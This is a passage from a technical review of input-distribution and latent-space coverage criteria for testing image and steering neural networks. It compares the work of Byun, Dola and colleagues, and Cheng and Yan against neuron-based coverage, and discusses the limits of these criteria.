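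Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed measuring coverage on this map in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*. A later, more precise version, Manifold Combination Coverage, divides each of d latent dimensions into k intervals that contain equal numbers of training images. Coverage is the share of the resulting k^d cells that contain at least one test image. In an example with two dimensions and ten intervals each, 45 digits occupied 34 of the 100 cells. Byun and colleagues had deliberately left out the digits 2 and 6, and when they decoded points from the empty cells, some of the images showed these digits. A tester can therefore see what kind of input a gap represents, which an inactive neuron does not show.

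The first experiment divided each of eight dimensions into three intervals, giving 6,561 cells. The 28,000 images of any one digit in EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, covered between 14% and 30% of the cells, and all ten digits together covered 84%. Neuron coverage was about 73% whether the set contained one digit or all ten. The map clearly separates digits, but a tester with labels already knows which digits are missing. The experiment did not test whether the network errs more often in some cells than in others.

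The number of cells also grows too quickly. The main experiments by Byun and colleagues used seven dimensions with five or six intervals each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A set of 10,000 images can cover at most 13% of the cells with five intervals and 4% with six.

### Counting pairs and triples

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) limits the number of combinations to cover by considering only a few latent dimensions at a time, an approach taken from combinatorial testing of ordinary software with many settings. Three latent dimensions with four bins each have 4³ = 64 complete combinations. There are three ways to choose a pair of dimensions, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of bins, for a total of 48. Each image covers three of these, one for each pair of dimensions, so full pairwise coverage needs at least 16 images. Sixteen are enough if the tester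 numbers the bins from 0 to 3, uses every combination of the first two dimensions once, and sets the third to the remainder of their sum after division by 4. These 16 images leave 48 of the 64 complete combinations untested.

k dimensions with b bins each have C(k, t) · b^t combinations of bins from t dimensions, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k dimensions. One of the autoencoders for CIFAR-10 has 63 useful dimensions. With 20 bins each, there are about 10⁸² combinations of bins from all 63 dimensions but only 318 million from three dimensions.

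The method takes several steps before it counts anything:

- An out-of-distribution detector discards images that do not resemble the training data. The main detector briefly retrains an encoder on the image and rejects the image if this improves the fit too much.
- The tester removes noise dimensions, in which the latent values hardly vary from one image to another.
- The method discards images whose latent values together lie unusually close to or far from the centre. In the experiments, the remaining region is meant to hold 99.99% of the distribution.

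In an example with simple white shapes on a black background, the detector rejected one of four test images because it was entirely black. The autoencoder had ten dimensions, five of them noise. Dividing each of the other five into four bins gave 20 single bins to cover, and the three remaining images covered 11 of them, or 55%. Two new images made with the decoder covered the other nine.

The toy network with three neurons shows how effective this can be. It misses many obstacles, although two correctly classified inputs reach full neuron coverage. Suppose a tester who knows nothing about the neurons divides each of the three input values into negative and positive. Four tests with the signs (−, −, −), (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +) cover all 12 sign combinations for pairs of values. With random values of the right sign, each of the last two tests exposes the error with probability 5/6,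 so at least one does with probability 0.97. Random testing needs ten inputs to reach the same probability. But this tester already knows which three quantities matter, whereas the autoencoder has to discover the relevant quantities for photographs.

Counting latent combinations also meets three requirements that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) set for coverage in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, as long as the autoencoder and bins stay fixed. New tests must never lower coverage, their order must not matter, and coverage must have a known maximum. The layer-wise criterion NLC does not meet all three, and Kim and colleagues found that the order of the tests could change its value by up to 10.42%. Their warning against equating coverage with diversity applies to latent coverage too, because much of the evidence for latent coverage concerns diversity.

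### Comparisons with neuron-based criteria

Byun and colleagues compared the criteria on nine networks, three each for digits, CIFAR-10 and steering. For digits and CIFAR-10, they started with a large pool of new and artificially corrupted images. For steering, the pool contained only images from new drives. They kept each image that increased coverage, up to 10,000 images. The table averages the published results for each group of three networks.

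| Selection | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Manifold coverage, 6 intervals | 7% | 11% | 51% |
| K-multisection coverage, 20 sections | 7% | 9% | 21% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 24% | 15% | – |
| The network's uncertainty, no coverage | 38% | 35% | 67% |

Byun and colleagues define these percentages as the share of selected images that the network gets wrong. By that definition, random selection should score about 8% for a digit classifier with 92% accuracy and about 31% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 69% accuracy, but it scores about 11% for both. Roughly 11% of the pool was selected, so the figures are probably the share of all misclassified images in the pool that were selected. Criteria that ran out of images to add before reaching 10,000 therefore score lower.

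Manifold coverage did very well on steering, where the images came from different drives than the training data, possibly because many frames from a drive look alike and the criterion skips images whose cell is already occupied. For digits and CIFAR-10, manifold coverage was no better than random selection. Choosing the images the network was most uncertain about found the most errors for all nine networks, and adding any coverage criterion to this rule reduced the number of errors found.

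Manifold coverage also produced steering tests whose mix of angles was closer to that of the training data, with a similarity of about 0.8 compared with 0.64 for random selection. Byun and colleagues count this as an advantage because they use the training data to approximate real use. But if the new drives are closer to real use, shifting the mix toward the training data makes the test less representative.

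Dola and colleagues first tested whether their measure responds to variety. With the white shapes, they compared adding images that had a new property, such as a new size, with adding nine times as many images that had no new property. In one case, about 12,300 images of a new size raised coverage from 61% to 71%, while 221,000 more images of the old sizes raised it only to 63%. The smaller addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. The exception was rotation, partly because a square rotated by 90 degrees looks the same.

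Dola and colleagues also added generated images to standard test sets. Their measure rose significantly more than neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and one form of surprise coverage, but not significantly more than strong neuron activation coverage or distance-based surprise coverage. This comparison favours the new measure, because they chose 20 bins so that the original test sets could not exceed 80% coverage, which left it more room to rise than a criterion already close to its maximum.

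The evidence that coverage correlates with errors is weaker than it looks. Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of errors found, and Kim and colleagues repeat that the correlation is strong. But each test set in this experiment contained the previous one plus the images from another bin, so coverage and the number of errors both had to rise. The number of images would have correlated with errors just as well.

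In another experiment, however, a large loss of coverage barely affected the detection of deliberately introduced faults. The experiment used mutation testing, which involves training faulty versions of a network and counting how many of them a test set exposes. The complete test set covered 59% of the latent combinations and exposed all the faulty versions. Digits tilted to the left covered 36% and also exposed all of them, while digits tilted to the right covered 33% and exposed 93%. Dola and colleagues conclude that mutation testing hardly responds to variety in the test set, which is plausible because the faults were not designed to depend on it.

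### Categories that new tests can overturn

*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) starts with categories that experts consider relevant to driving. For a vehicle detector, these might be the time (day or night) and whether there is a vehicle ahead. Every input has exactly one value in each category, and inputs with the same values form a believed equivalence class. An evaluation function assigns a result to each test, such as whether the detector was right. A class holds as long as all available tests in it have the same result.

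When a new test gives a different result, the engineers must decide whether the network is faulty. If they judge that it is, they change it. Otherwise the categories are too coarse, and they split an existing value or add a category. Cheng and Yan imagine a detector that overlooks a white truck in heavy snow. The engineers could add a category for snow and divide vehicles into white and non-white. Overlooking the truck is still an error, though, and the refinement only records where it occurred. Adding a category can always remove the contradiction, because the engineers can define it so that the new test has one value and all earlier tests have the other.

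Refining the partition can also leave gaps in a test set that used to be complete. Fifty categories with two values each have 2^50 full combinations but only 4,900 pairs of values from different categories. Suppose the tests cover all these pairs, and the engineers then split one value in two. The old value formed 98 pairs with values of the other 49 categories. The tests still cover each of these pairs with at least one of the two new values, so at most 98 pairs are uncovered, and at most 98 additional tests restore full pair coverage.

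For numerical inputs, the procedure can run automatically. When a new input contradicts an earlier one, the program moves it in small steps towards several of its nearest neighbours until the result changes. It uses the shortest of these distances to decide where to cut the range of one variable. Cheng and Yan applied this to a lane-keeping network with six inputs. The result was the network's steering angle, sorted into five groups, and each variable's range started as a single interval.

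| Tests | Lateral velocity | Yaw rate | Lateral deviation | Relative yaw angle | Previous steering | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 39 | 21 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| 80,000 | 41 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 3 |

Cheng and Yan attribute the slowdown to most new tests agreeing with earlier ones. But the final intervals form 11.7 million combinations, and 80,000 tests can cover at most 0.7% of them. A test that falls into an empty combination counts as consistent because there is no earlier test to compare it with. The intervals also depend on the order in which the program tries the variables. After 1,000 tests in the reverse order, lateral velocity still had one interval instead of 28.

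These classes also stop being valid when the network is retrained, because its outputs determine the boundaries between them. In the lane-keeping experiment, inputs in one class share a steering group, which may be right for some of them and wrong for others, as in the Bremen equivalence classes.

### Dependence on the autoencoder

A coverage measure based on an autoencoder depends on the autoencoder rather than on the tested network. For CIFAR-10, Dola and colleagues tried autoencoders with 11, 25 and 63 useful dimensions. With 20 bins per dimension, these have 1.3 million, 18 million and 318 million combinations of bins across three dimensions, so "full coverage" of the same images means something different for each autoencoder. Measured coverage also varied between types of autoencoder, and was highest for those whose latent values came closest to the intended normal distribution.

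In an ideal autoencoder with 20 bins, each combination of three bins would hold one image in 8,000, and a random set of 10,000 images would cover about 71% of the combinations. If a representative set covers less, as the MNIST test images do at 59%, the shortfall probably reflects defects in the map more than gaps in the test. About 24,000 random images would raise the expected coverage to 95%, even if the network misclassified all of them.

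The coverage figure also depends on the detector. Out of 2,000 generated images, three detectors accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) acknowledges that whether an input counts as valid depends on the detection method. ODIN, the most selective of the three, uses a classifier's output probabilities. If that classifier is the network under test, the coverage figure again depends on that network.

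Rare dangers are a more serious problem. If the training images contain no fallen trees, the autoencoder isn't trained to represent them. A detector that works as intended will discard a photograph of a fallen tree, and the report may show 100% coverage without it. Without a detector, as in Manifold Combination Coverage, the encoder assigns the photograph to some cell, and the tester may count it as an ordinary image. A careful tester would keep all discarded images and report the network's errors on them separately.

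*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) addresses part of this problem with CIT4DNN, which generates images for chosen latent combinations. It can also target thin outer regions that hold little of the distribution, producing unusual versions of known things, such as a digit with an extremely thick stroke. This would not produce a fallen tree, because a fallen tree is not an extreme value of anything the autoencoder has learned.

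Generated images can also be too easy. Byun and Rayadurgam tested a digit classifier with 99.15% accuracy on real validation images and found that it classified 99.67% of 300,256 generated images correctly. They collected 1,000 apparent errors, but inspection showed that only 663 were valid and the rest were mislabelled or confusing even to people. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, try to reduce mislabelling by taking a single step in the latent space from a real image towards other classes. They report that the generated images stay close in meaning to the originals across five datasets and ten networks. This makes the images more useful for finding errors, but not for estimating how often errors occur.

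Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that black-box criteria were still largely limited to images and classification. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) also uses only three image datasets.

### One input class, several responses

The greybox objection is that a network may respond in different ways to inputs that a tester has put into one class. Cheng and Yan themselves note that dividing driving scenarios by their description does not guarantee similar behaviour within a class. In the toy network, one in six tests with the signs (+, −, +) would cover the class without revealing the error.

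Recording active neurons would not help here, because the same two neurons are on throughout the class. Hidden-layer activity can help when the network reacts to something that the autoencoder discards. Reconstruction error is measured over the whole image, so a small, distant pedestrian contributes little to it. In an ImageNet experiment, Dola and colleagues shrank the images from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels for the autoencoder, while the classifiers had been trained on the larger images. This reduces an object seven pixels wide to a single pixel, so two images that differ only in that object may fall into the same latent class even if the classifier labels them differently.

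Dola and colleagues also kept finding errors as they added latent bins one by one, which they take as a sign that their measure tracks errors. But a useful partition should separate safe inputs from dangerous ones, and single bins do not do this if every bin contains errors. Combinations of bins might separate them better, but the experiment did not test this.

The comparison by Byun and colleagues gives some support to using a network's internal structure. Testing with surprise coverage, which uses the tested network's hidden layers, found more of the errors on digits and CIFAR-10 than testing with manifold coverage did. The test pools contained no adversarial images, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use, although *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) describes surprise coverage as studied only with adversarial attacks. For both kinds of image classifier, however, using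 the network's output uncertainty found more errors than either method, and measuring it requires no access to the hidden layers.
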